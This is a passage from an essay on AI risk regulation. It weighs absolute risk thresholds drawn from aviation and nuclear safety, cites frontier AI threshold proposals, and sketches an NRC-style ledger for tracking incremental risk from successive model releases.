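The other reply is to add an absolute limit that applies whatever the comparison shows, as some other industries do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, who cite Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, the US aviation standard is that failures preventing a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. A regulator sets the aviation limit, so a manufacturer can't choose one that suits its own aircraft.

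Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a cautious version for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommended that companies set risk limits and use them to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards. Companies would base everyday decisions mainly on those capability limits, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a developer will accept a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million in economic damage. Experts might estimate that once a model scores 60% on a certain hacking benchmark, the developer needs a given level of security to stay within that limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* would make developers responsible for showing that they are below the threshold, and suggests that this could encourage them to release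 models in stages.

An absolute threshold requires the risk estimate that comparisons were meant to avoid. If experts estimate a yearly risk at between 0.001% and 1%, they can't tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 0.1%. Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates of some risks are too uncertain to use. For those risks, they would define limits by describing harmful scenarios or, where that is also impossible, by capabilities.

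The NRC's approach suggests how to use a backstop without precisely estimating the total for every release. An AI regulator could let developers record increases below 0.05 points in the ledger without further justification. For increases between 0.05 and 0.2 points, the developer would also have to show that the total was below the absolute limit, and the regulator would normally refuse anything larger. The ledger would keep many tiny increases from adding up unnoticed, and developers would have to estimate the total only for releases with larger increases.

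The estimates would still be much worse than the nuclear industry's, which draw on decades of data about how often pumps and valves fail. A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it considers intolerable. It could also adopt the NRC's approach to plants that appear to be far over the ceiling. If there were strong signs that the total risk from AI models was already too high, the next developer would have to find a way to lower it and could not simply argue that its own release added very little.
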